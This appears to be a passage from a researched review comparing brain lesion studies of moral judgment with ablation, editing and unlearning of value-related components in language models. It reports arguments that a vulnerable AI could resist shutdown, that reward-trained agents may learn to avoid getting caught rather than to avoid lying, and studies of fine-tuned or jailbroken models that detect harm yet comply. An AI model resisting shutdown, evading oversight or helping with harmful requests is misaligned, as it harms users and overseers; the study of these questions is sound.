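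Their remedy is artificial vulnerability. As Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, the system would have internal variables that represent its own health, and would try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio says the system must plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. Simply threatening to shut it down for bad behaviour might only teach it to avoid getting caught.

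Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated agents that each had to maintain their own well-being. Some could observe a partner's internal state, while others had their own state linked to the partner's. In three simple environments, only the agents with linked states helped their partners.

Suppose, for example, that giving away food lowers an agent's well-being by 1 unit and raises its partner's by 4. An agent that knows this but counts only its own well-being loses 1 by sharing, so it keeps the food. If it also counts half of its partner's gain as its own, sharing brings −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1, so it shares.

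All of the agents were vulnerable, so vulnerability alone did not make them help. It isn't enough in people either, since sociopaths, as Crable notes, fear consequences for themselves. The link to the partner led agents to help, and a designer could arguably get the same result by rewarding an agent directly for its partner's welfare.

Making an AI system vulnerable could also be dangerous. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists self-preservation among the aims that agents with very different final goals are likely to share, because an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goal. A system that also valued its health as an end in itself would have one more reason to resist being switched off. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues, contrary to Damasio's group, that a superintelligence can be aligned only if it does not try to preserve itself.

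The comparison with sociopaths is doubtful too. Sociopaths are dangerous partly because they want things for themselves and don't mind who gets hurt. A system with no feelings might not want anything for itself.

### Where human values come from

Another proposal is to work out the computations that make people care about each other and build them into an AI system. The learning rates that Gueguen and colleagues estimated are one small piece of such a computation. Supporters point out that young children and even chimpanzees help others without years of moral training, which suggests something innate to copy. Sceptics reply that human kindness may be stable only among people with roughly equal power. Humans treat many animals badly, and an AI system with copied human instincts might treat humans the same way if they were much weaker than it.

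Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, sets out a detailed hypothesis about these instincts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex and amygdala, and a part that contains innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of the circuits he proposes works roughly like this:

reaction = importance of the encounter × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

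In Byrnes's theory, friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so a friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's feels bad. The same circuit would therefore produce both compassion and spite, and anyone who copied it would get both. Byrnes guesses that the signals about other people's feelings come from somewhere in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, which would fit the finding that damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes makes people less willing to work to benefit a stranger. But he calls the specific circuits speculative, and the lesion results would fit many other theories equally well.

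According to a rival account, culture plays a much larger role. People learn concepts such as fairness mainly from language, and then learn to find it rewarding to live up to them. A language model learns from much the same language, so it should form similar concepts. But EVR kept his concepts and stopped acting on them, which shows why having the concepts would not be enough. The account can explain his case because it treats a concept and its link to reward as separate. A developer would have to get both right, and a model's excellent answers about ethics would be evidence only that it had the concepts.

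In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from February 2026, Byrnes argues that agents that learn by maximising rewards will be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent it. In such agents, he says, a rule against lying tends to turn into a rule against getting caught. He doesn't think this is true of current language models, because he believes they get their abilities mostly from imitating people, who are generally not ruthless. A commenter objected that developers are increasingly training language models with rewards, and that these models might still keep humanlike goals because they started from imitation. If Byrnes is right, brain lesions are a poor comparison for reward-maximising agents, because the agents would never have had the values that the patients lost.

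### How models differ from brains

Ablation is more precise than a stroke, and engineers can undo it by restoring the original weights. But if a change removes the values of one copy of a model, making the same change to any identical copy will remove its values too, whereas the damage from strokes varies from person to person.

The vmPFC lies in roughly the same place in everyone, so researchers can study patients as a group. In a model, training determines what each component does, so a head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. Liga and colleagues had to search for the relevant heads separately in each of their 14 models. Even a brain region with a fixed location may have more than one function, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some regions seem to have many by nature.

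Brains reorganise after damage, sometimes for years, but a model's weights don't change after ablation unless someone retrains it. Ablation may therefore make a component look more important than a lesion would, because the rest of the model hasn't been retrained to compensate.

The most important difference is probably that language models have no body. Weaker emotional responses, which normally involve the skin and heart, probably explain the vmPFC patients' unusual judgments. A model might have a component that marks an action as bad without any bodily response, but the lesion evidence gives no reason to assume that this component would fail in the same way.

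### Predictions that experiments can test

Research on language shows how to test a comparison between damaged brains and damaged models. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, make errors when they name pictures. Some confuse meanings and say "dog" for a cat, while others confuse sounds and say "mat". In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures. They then tested it on a standard set of 175 pictures to see whether it had trouble with the same ones as 88 patients.

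The model produces pieces of written words and has no stage for assembling sounds, so Yang and colleagues predicted that its errors would match the patients' when meaning was the problem, but not when sound was. Six of the eight types of response matched moderately well, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two types they expected not to match, real words that only sound similar and unrecognisable made-up words, had correlations of about 0.1, which could be chance. One of the six matching types, made-up words that resembled the right answer, also involves sound, but the researchers had made no firm prediction about it.

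By the same reasoning, lesion findings about values should carry over only where a model does the same kind of processing as the brain. The argument then makes several predictions:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Removing a few components harms moral choices much more than mathematics or factual recall | All of them get worse together |
| Removing other components harms reasoning and spares moral choices | Moral choices fail whenever reasoning does |
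| A damaged model still states a rule correctly but breaks it during a task, as EVR did | Its statements and its actions change together |
| If one system evaluates everything, the damage also harms choices about money or safety | Only moral choices change |

Researchers should compare each test with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen components, because almost any damage will change some answers. They should also use one set of questions to select the target components and another to test them. Liga and colleagues found that using the same questions for both makes components look more specialised than they are.

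## Removing evaluative components from language models

In November 2026, Liga and colleagues published the closest thing to a lesion study of moral judgment in language models. They looked for the attention heads that affect a model's moral answers, checked whether those heads also affect other judgments, and then removed them. They used seven base models, which are trained only to predict text, and seven versions of those models trained further to follow instructions. All 14 are small by current standards, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights.

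### How copying a head's output measures its effect

An attention head that affects a model's answer to a moral question might respond to morality, to good and bad of any kind, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Five people who did not know what results the researchers expected rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs in which nearly all the raters saw the intended difference.

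| What the pair is about | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic |
| Nobody's conduct | 40 | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

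The researchers gave a model one phrase at a time, followed by "is morally" or just "is", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of 28 words. A phrase's score, S, is the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "right", minus the total probability of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". If a model gives the comforting phrase a score of 0.6 and the mocking phrase a score of −0.4, its preference for the better version is the difference, 1.0.

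The next step is to run the model on the mocking phrase again, but with one head's output copied from the run on the comforting phrase. If the score rises from −0.4 to −0.3, that head has an effect of 0.1:

effect of a head = S(worse phrase, with the head's output copied from the better phrase) − S(worse phrase)

The researchers did this for every head in turn, then divided the size of each head's effect by the total for all the heads to get that head's share. If the effects add up to 2, a head with an effect of 0.1 has a share of 5%.

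Raw effects can be badly misleading without this step. In the first search, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) in one Llama model had a reliably larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones. But the neutral phrases also differed in their wording and answer words. When the researchers compared the moral phrases with identically worded judgments about other matters, such as manners and prudence, the average effect of a head was almost the same for both.

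### The same heads for morals, manners and prudence

In each model, Liga and colleagues picked the ten heads that had appeared most related to morality in the first search, which used a separate set of phrases. They then tested these heads on the 227 new pairs and divided the heads' share on moral pairs by their share on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the heads specialise in morality.

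The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Both fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as no meaningful difference. The heads also respond to more than the word "morally", because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads.

The ten heads' role doesn't seem to depend on judging anyone's conduct. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on judgments of conduct. Their share was somewhat smaller for phrases about things, such as harvests. So these heads seem to belong to a general system for telling good from bad, with a slight leaning towards what concerns people.

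The models do have some information about which standard applies. When completing a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they favoured the human raters' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also erased the direction associated with moral words from the activations of eight models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all. A small part of the models' moral judgment therefore seems to be specific to morality.

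*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* puts more emphasis on the part specific to morality. It reports that directions for different moral concerns share a component about 20 times as large as the one in matched non-moral comparisons. The two results are compatible, because a model can represent morality as a distinct topic and still use general-purpose heads for moral judgments. The shared component might also reflect emotion, since moral statements tend to be emotionally charged and the tests did not separate morality from emotion.

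### Components that only look moral

Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a separate, smaller network has learned to pick out of a model's activations. In one Llama model, 91 features looked moral, with an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. But the moral prompts ended in "morally", and most of the neutral ones ended in "typically" or a similar word. When the researchers swapped the endings, activity fell to 0.007 on the moral prompts and rose to 0.096 on the neutral ones. The features were mostly responding to the last word, and similar ones responded strongly even to a phrase about a harvest if it ended in "is morally". A lesion researcher would make the same mistake by concluding that patients had lost their morals because they could no longer read the word "wrong".

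Choosing and testing components on the same data is misleading too, because some heads score high on any set of phrases by luck. Testing on new phrases removes the luck, but a model uses its heads slightly differently for any two sets of phrases. Heads chosen on moral phrases may therefore still score a little higher on new moral phrases than on other phrases, even if they have no special connection with morality.

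The researchers therefore selected heads using moral pairs and, separately, using pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, ten heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had 1.04 times as large a share on the other half as on the pairs about other norms. For ten heads chosen on pairs about other norms, the corresponding ratio on new pairs of that kind was 1.01. When the researchers searched for the most specifically moral heads, the ratio on new pairs reached 1.7 in some models, but so did the ratio for heads chosen to separate two of the non-moral standards from the other two. Someone who had looked only for moral heads would probably have found some, but could have found heads for etiquette and prudence just as easily.

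### What remains after the heads are gone

To remove the ten heads, Liga and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all the prompts, so it no longer carried information about any particular phrase. When the prompt included "morally", this reduced the typical model's preference by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Removing ten random heads reduced it by about 1%.

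They repeated the removal with 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public set of test questions. Half describe something acceptable, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and half something unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two halves' average scores by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

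This is a large effect for so few heads, but the models could still distinguish most of the scenarios. Given a random pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable scenario, a typical intact model scores the acceptable one higher about 90% of the time, compared with about 86% after the removal. The drop is small because scores can move closer together without changing order. If two scenarios score 0.50 and −0.50, and the removal shrinks these scores to 0.31 and −0.31, the difference falls by 38% but the order stays the same.

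Evaluation in these models is partly localized. The ten heads are only 2% of the heads in the smallest Llama model, but removing them took away 23% of the preference on moral pairs. Most of the judgment doesn't depend on them, though. They also weren't the most important heads, since removing the ten with the largest share of the effect took away 41% of the preference.

The damage also looks different from that of a vmPFC lesion. The patients gave unusual answers to only some dilemmas, whereas the models became less emphatic about nearly everything. The study did not test mathematics or factual recall, so it can't show whether a model could lose its values and keep its other abilities.

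One control experiment suggests that the ten heads matter more for evaluating the options than for reading them. The researchers showed the models both versions of a pair, labelled A and B, and had them choose one. Removing the ten heads weakened the preference for the better version by 24% on moral pairs, compared with 5% for random heads. When the models only had to say which option contained a certain word, the same removal had an effect of only 7%, about as small as that of removing random heads. But in the choice between versions, removing the ten heads weakened the preference more than removing any of the random sets did in only six of the 14 models, and in two models it strengthened the preference.

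Training the models to follow instructions barely changed how the work was divided among the heads. The patterns for the base model and its instruction-trained version correlated at 0.88 or higher in six of the seven cases. These models therefore seem to acquire most of their mechanisms for telling good from bad by learning to predict human writing, before anyone trains them to behave well.

### When other components compensate

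When a researcher removes an attention head, later components receive different activations and may respond differently, so a model can compensate within a single run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes an early example in which removing one attention layer led another to make up for it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect across several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot.

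*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of compensation in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing the name, but removing all three changes the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects added together, so a researcher who removed only one group at a time would underestimate both. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in another small model, the compensation grew as researchers removed ten heads one after another.

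In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that components like the eight heads work against the main ones all along, rather than switching on as spares when the main ones fail. If two people lean on a door from opposite sides and one steps away, the door moves even though the other is pushing no harder than before.

They tested this by weakening a component's signal gradually. In their model, the contribution of another component is

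contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. "Own" is what the second component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right answer. With half the signal it contributes −0.5, and with no signal it contributes 1, so it appears to compensate for the loss. A backup component that switched on only after much of the signal was lost would instead stay at −2 until then.

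Ahmad and colleagues studied models that had to judge whether statements were true. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly. Of these, 52 worked against the signal and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also fitted the formula, and all seven worked against the signal. This is good evidence that many apparent spares are already active, although the other 13 components in the first group did not clearly fit.

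On either account, removing a component can understate how much it normally contributes, so the figure of 37% to 39% for the ten evaluative heads may be too low. But replacing a head's output with an average can also damage the model generally. In two of the smaller models that Liga and colleagues tested, replacing some random sets of ten heads eliminated the preference. Without that comparison, the ten evaluative heads in those models would have seemed responsible for all of their judgment.

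### Removing a direction

A researcher can also leave every head in place and erase a direction v from the activations h. Adding a number α to the usual formula sets the strength of the change:

new h = h − α(v · h)v

For example, if h = (10, 5) is a list of two activations and the direction v is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product v · h is 6 + 4 = 10. With α = 1, the new activations are (10 − 6, 5 − 8) = (4, −3), whose dot product with v is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so nothing is left along that direction. With α = 2, they are (−2, −11), whose dot product with v is −10. This reverses the component along v instead of removing it, so a deed that had scored as good would score as equally bad.

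Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used this method to test whether models confuse different kinds of good. They wrote 68 sentences that combined good, neutral and bad deeds with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. Another 68 mentioned the same deeds alongside cheap or expensive objects, such as a watch worn by a nurse at a kidney donation. People's ratings of the grammar and of the deeds were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

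In a small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Its estimates of the objects' value correlated more strongly with its moral ratings (0.73) than with the actual prices (0.30). Moral content affected its ratings of grammar and value, but neither bad grammar nor a cheap watch lowered its moral rating of a good deed.

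Many of the models mixed up at least two kinds of good, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept morality, grammar and price about as separate as people do. The number of weights in a model did not predict how much it mixed them up.

The researchers then changed the moral direction in the small Qwen model, one layer at a time. This raised the correlation between the model's estimates of value and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The model's grammar ratings also improved, while its estimates of animal size did not change consistently. As intended, the change weakened the model's moral judgment, and its correlation with human ratings on a separate set of moral scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

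However, Cho and colleagues used α = 2 in these experiments because removing the moral direction, with α = 1, had not given reliable results when they checked the method. The improvements therefore came from reversing the direction. Perhaps a reversed signal at one layer cancels moral information that reaches the answer through other layers. If so, removing the direction at a single layer might do little, and the direction would be another partly localized component that a model can largely do without.

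The results might also help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one area makes it behave badly in others. Cho and colleagues suggest that different kinds of good may already be close together in the model before fine-tuning, but they have not yet tested this.

### Do models have a common currency?

According to the common currency hypothesis, the vmPFC puts every kind of value on one scale. The ten evaluative heads look like a machine version of this, because removing them weakens morals, manners and prudence alike. In some ways the models fit the hypothesis better than people do. Patients with vmPFC damage worked less than other people to benefit a stranger but just as much to benefit themselves, whereas the heads showed no such specialisation.

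Reversing the moral direction improved price estimates, which counts against the hypothesis, although the confusion between moral and economic value seems to support it. If a model used one scale for both, disturbing that scale should have made its price estimates worse. Moral goodness seems to have interfered with estimates that the model could base on other information.

Estimating a watch's price is also different from wanting the watch, and the hypothesis is about what people want. Neither study ran the best test, which would have a model trade one kind of good against another, as the people with dementia did when they weighed money against electric shocks to someone else.

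### Recognising harm and declining to help

These experiments all concern judgments rather than conduct. Refusing a harmful request is a simple form of moral conduct for a language model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues investigated whether models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

One study compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. These tokens differ because the software adds a few formatting markers after every request. At the end of the request, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, the activations depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request that the model wrongly accepted therefore had activations like those of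 other harmful requests at the first token, and like those of accepted requests at the second.

The researchers then computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either one to the activations made a model decline harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer usually stayed "No" when they added the refusal direction, which suggests that the model could refuse a request it still classed as harmless.

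A commenter on the LessWrong post of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out a weakness in this test, which counts the answer "No" as a refusal. A direction that only makes negative words more likely would produce "No" however the model interpreted the request. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, by making the words that models use to refuse more likely. The test is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction, but the comparison of activations at the two points doesn't depend on this test.

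Zhao and colleagues also studied models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The models' replies changed, but their internal signal of harmfulness stayed much the same. Some prompts designed to get around refusals also lowered the refusal signal more than the harmfulness signal. The researchers used the surviving harmfulness signal to detect harmful requests. In one Qwen model, it correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion to get around refusals, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, which made models safer without reducing their general abilities.

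*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites several studies in which safety behaviour depended on less than 1% of a model's weights.

The fine-tuned models are the closest match so far for the gap between EVR's judgment and his conduct. They still detect that a request is harmful, but they help anyway. However, refusing is a single, heavily trained response to one request, while EVR had trouble running his whole life. The change also came from fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that removing one component would have the same result.

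## Editing the values of a trained model

Removing a component damages a model, but engineers usually want to change one particular thing and leave the rest alone. Model editing aims to do this. Researchers first developed it to change facts a model had learned, and have since tried it on moral judgments and values.

### How to edit a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

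1. The model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They leave the noise in but copy some of the saved activations back. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information about the fact.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations of one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and little came from its attention heads.

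The next step changes the weights of one such block. The subject's name produces a list of numbers, k, called a key, and the weights turn the key into an output that carries information about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers search for an output that makes the model predict "Paris", then adjust the weights so that k produces it. In a simplified version of their method, this affects any other key q as follows:

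change in output for q = (q · k) / (k · k) × (new output for k − old output for k)

For the Space Needle, q equals k, so the fraction is 1 and the output gets the full change. If another subject's key has nothing in common with k, the fraction is 0 and nothing changes. A similar landmark with a fraction of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. The full method, called ROME, also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit these side effects.

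An edit then has to work on the edited prompt, carry over to paraphrases, and leave similar subjects unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the right answer was the more likely one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

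These edits work in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change the landmark it gives for Seattle. Changing that takes a second edit. So ROME changes what the model associates with a name, which is a smaller change than changing a person's belief.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that an edit works best in the layer that stores the fact. They traced 652 facts through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then tried to edit each one at several different layers.

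The traces did not predict where the edits would work. At ROME's usual layer, edits did slightly worse on facts that seemed to be stored there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the traces raised this to only 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer probably mattered mainly because edits at the last layer worked poorly. Knowing where a fact seemed to be stored was hardly more useful for erasing it than for changing it.

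Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute, much as a newsreader can change a story that a reporter wrote. A successful edit therefore shows only that editing that layer can change the answer, not that the original information was stored there. Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, and tracing shows where information passes through.

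In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with truthfulness, a broader disposition. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, they picked the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a direction for truthfulness to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads.

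But the researchers then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the random heads now often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 worked equally well on their own. The random heads had seemed irrelevant earlier only because the first kind of edit was poor. The experiment covered only one small model and one set of questions, but it shows that a comparison with random components can mislead when the edit is weak.

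### Editing a moral judgment

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, tried to change moral judgments in the same way as facts. They used GPT-4 to help write more than 1,200 edits, such as making a model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They then tested several methods on GPT-2 XL, including ROME, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. A score of 1 means that the model always gave the new judgment:

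| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

When ROME edits a model's judgment of cheating, the new judgment usually disappears if the prompt says "committing academic dishonesty" instead of "cheating". Someone who had really changed their mind about cheating would not change it back on hearing a synonym. ROME did much better on paraphrases of facts, but these were an easier test because they kept the subject's name.

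Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's success where ROME failed may mean that models spread moral reasoning more widely than facts. The results are weak evidence for this, because ROME ties each edit to the exact words for the action, and that would explain its failure just as well.

The edits barely affected judgments of similar actions. The average change in probability was below 0.3 percentage points with every method, but the researchers warn that their tests of this were limited.

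In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited either what a model would do in a scenario or how it judged an action, and could make it kinder or more harmful. Unlike Ripa and Davies, they report that the edits also shifted the model's moral choices across many other scenarios. The two studies used different models and measures. Ripa and Davies looked at the probability of particular words after short phrases, which could easily miss a general shift in how a model answers moral questions. The possibility that edits spread matters more for safety, because someone who corrects one judgment might unknowingly change others.

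Editing facts can have unexpected effects too. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues compared longer answers from original and edited models to the same prompts (*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, 2026). One language model described possible differences between the two sets of answers, and another checked whether each description helped to tell new answers apart. After knowledge editing, an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences passed this check on prompts about attitudes and personality, as did about 37 of 50 on prompts about stereotypes. Most were slight. On the attitude and personality prompts, the checking model would correctly tell an edited model's answer from an original model's about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The counts include consistent differences of any kind, such as style, so they don't show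 how often the edits affected values.

### Neurons linked to values

Two groups have tried to change broader values by editing individual neurons. Both used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include achievement, benevolence and tradition. They changed the neurons' activations while the model was running and left its weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the edit is switched off.

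In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions while adopting a value or its opposite. They selected neurons that were active at least 3 percentage points more often in one case than in the other. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fewer than 0.4% of neurons met this threshold, mostly in the middle layers. To strengthen a value, they amplified the neurons that were more active when the model adopted it and suppressed those that were more active when it adopted the opposite.

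Another language model scored how strongly the answers expressed each value, from 1 to 5. For openness to change, the average was 4.68 after an edit towards the value and 2.21 after an edit against it. For self-enhancement, the averages were 4.08 and 1.20. Editing random neurons made little difference. Editing more neurons raised the scores but made the writing worse, so the researchers chose the 3-point threshold as a compromise.

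However, three other methods of choosing neurons also raised openness to change to between 4.20 and 4.42. These methods may have picked many of the same neurons, or many different sets may work, as Wang and Veitch found for heads. The researchers also told the model to "forget who you are" and immerse itself in the value while they were looking for the neurons, so some of the neurons may help the model play a character, whatever its own dispositions are.

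Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, found a direction for each value, then chose the neurons whose outputs pointed most strongly along or against it. Editing 3% of the neurons in the middle layers of a Llama model raised the share of answers that favoured achievement from 6% to 52%, and 98% of the answers were still fluent. Editing 5% raised the share to 64%, with 93% of answers fluent. Editing random neurons again had almost no effect. Edits for all ten values lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 65.7% to 64.1% on average, and two other models' scores hardly changed.

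The researchers also measured how far an edit for one value, A, spills over onto another, B:

leakage from A to B = rise in B after an edit for A / rise in B after an edit for B

Suppose an edit for achievement raises the share of answers favouring power by 10 points, while an edit for power raises it by 25. The leakage is 10/25, or 0.4. Leakage averaged 0.402 across all pairs of values, compared with 0.673 for a method that adds a whole direction to the activations. So an edit for one value raised the others, on average, by about 40% as much as edits aimed at them did. Most of the leakage was between related values, which Schwartz's theory also expects to go together in people.

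Yang and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate the change. The questions asked for advice, such as whether Hannah should try to become a partner at her firm or switch to a career that excites her. An answer counted as a success only if it favoured the option that fitted the value, so a balanced list of pros and cons counted as a failure. Part of the rise from 6% to 52% may therefore come from the model taking sides more often.

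### A moral bias from fine-tuning

Studies disagree about whether vmPFC damage weakens the Knobe effect, the tendency to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the effect in models before and after fine-tuning. The models rated how intentional the side effects were in 80 scenarios, from 0 to 10. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones:

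| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, the difference was 3.15 in an earlier study of 22 people who rated some of the same scenarios. Fine-tuning seems to have introduced most of the bias, although the original models may simply have been worse at using the scale.

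After fine-tuning, the activations for harmful and helpful side effects differed most in the middle and later layers. To undo the bias, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at a single layer with those from the original model. This almost eliminated the difference in ratings.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is localized, but copying in the original model's activations at layer 11 replaces the work of all of the first 11 layers, because those activations depend on everything the model has computed up to that point. The table also shows the best result from all the layers they tried. The experiment does show that the later fine-tuned layers don't produce the bias when they receive the original model's activations.

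The patch also undid some useful training. Mistral's score on a truthfulness test fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, close to the original model's 42.6%, and Gemma's fell by about 5 points. The researchers describe the losses as minor, but they averaged four tests, and gains on two others nearly offset Mistral's large loss on truthfulness.

### Whether a changed score is a changed value

EVR still gave good answers to questions about right and wrong after his conduct changed, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change. Testing an edited model this way could lead to the opposite mistake, because the model's answers might change while its conduct stays the same.

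All of these studies measured models' statements. Even when Huang and colleagues edited "behaviour", they mostly tested it by asking the model what it would do in an imaginary scenario. The gap between statements and actions may be smaller in a language model than in a person, because a model also acts by producing text. But the fine-tuned models recognised harmful requests and helped anyway, so a model's conduct can still contradict its judgment.

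A better test would resemble the one in which patients squeezed a handle to earn money for a stranger. Researchers could edit a model to be more benevolent and then give it a long job, such as arranging travel for a group, without mentioning values. One traveller would need help that took many extra steps and did not advance the job. If the edited model helped more often than the original, even when the researchers reworded the task, the edit would have changed its behaviour as well as its answers.

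## Unlearning: removing knowledge or dispositions from a model

Model editing replaces one answer or tendency with another, while unlearning aims to remove something a model has learned, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses or a habit of deceiving people. It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked.

Suppose a model used to answer questions about how a certain virus spreads, but no longer does after unlearning. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but something prevents the model from using it to answer. It is also possible that the model can still answer but is no longer disposed to. These three cases can look the same to a user.

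EVR's conduct alone could not show whether he had forgotten how to treat people or had stopped acting on what he knew. Direct questions, such as Saver and Damasio's, showed that he still knew. Questions are less useful with an unlearned model, because engineers may have trained it not to give the answers the questions are meant to elicit.

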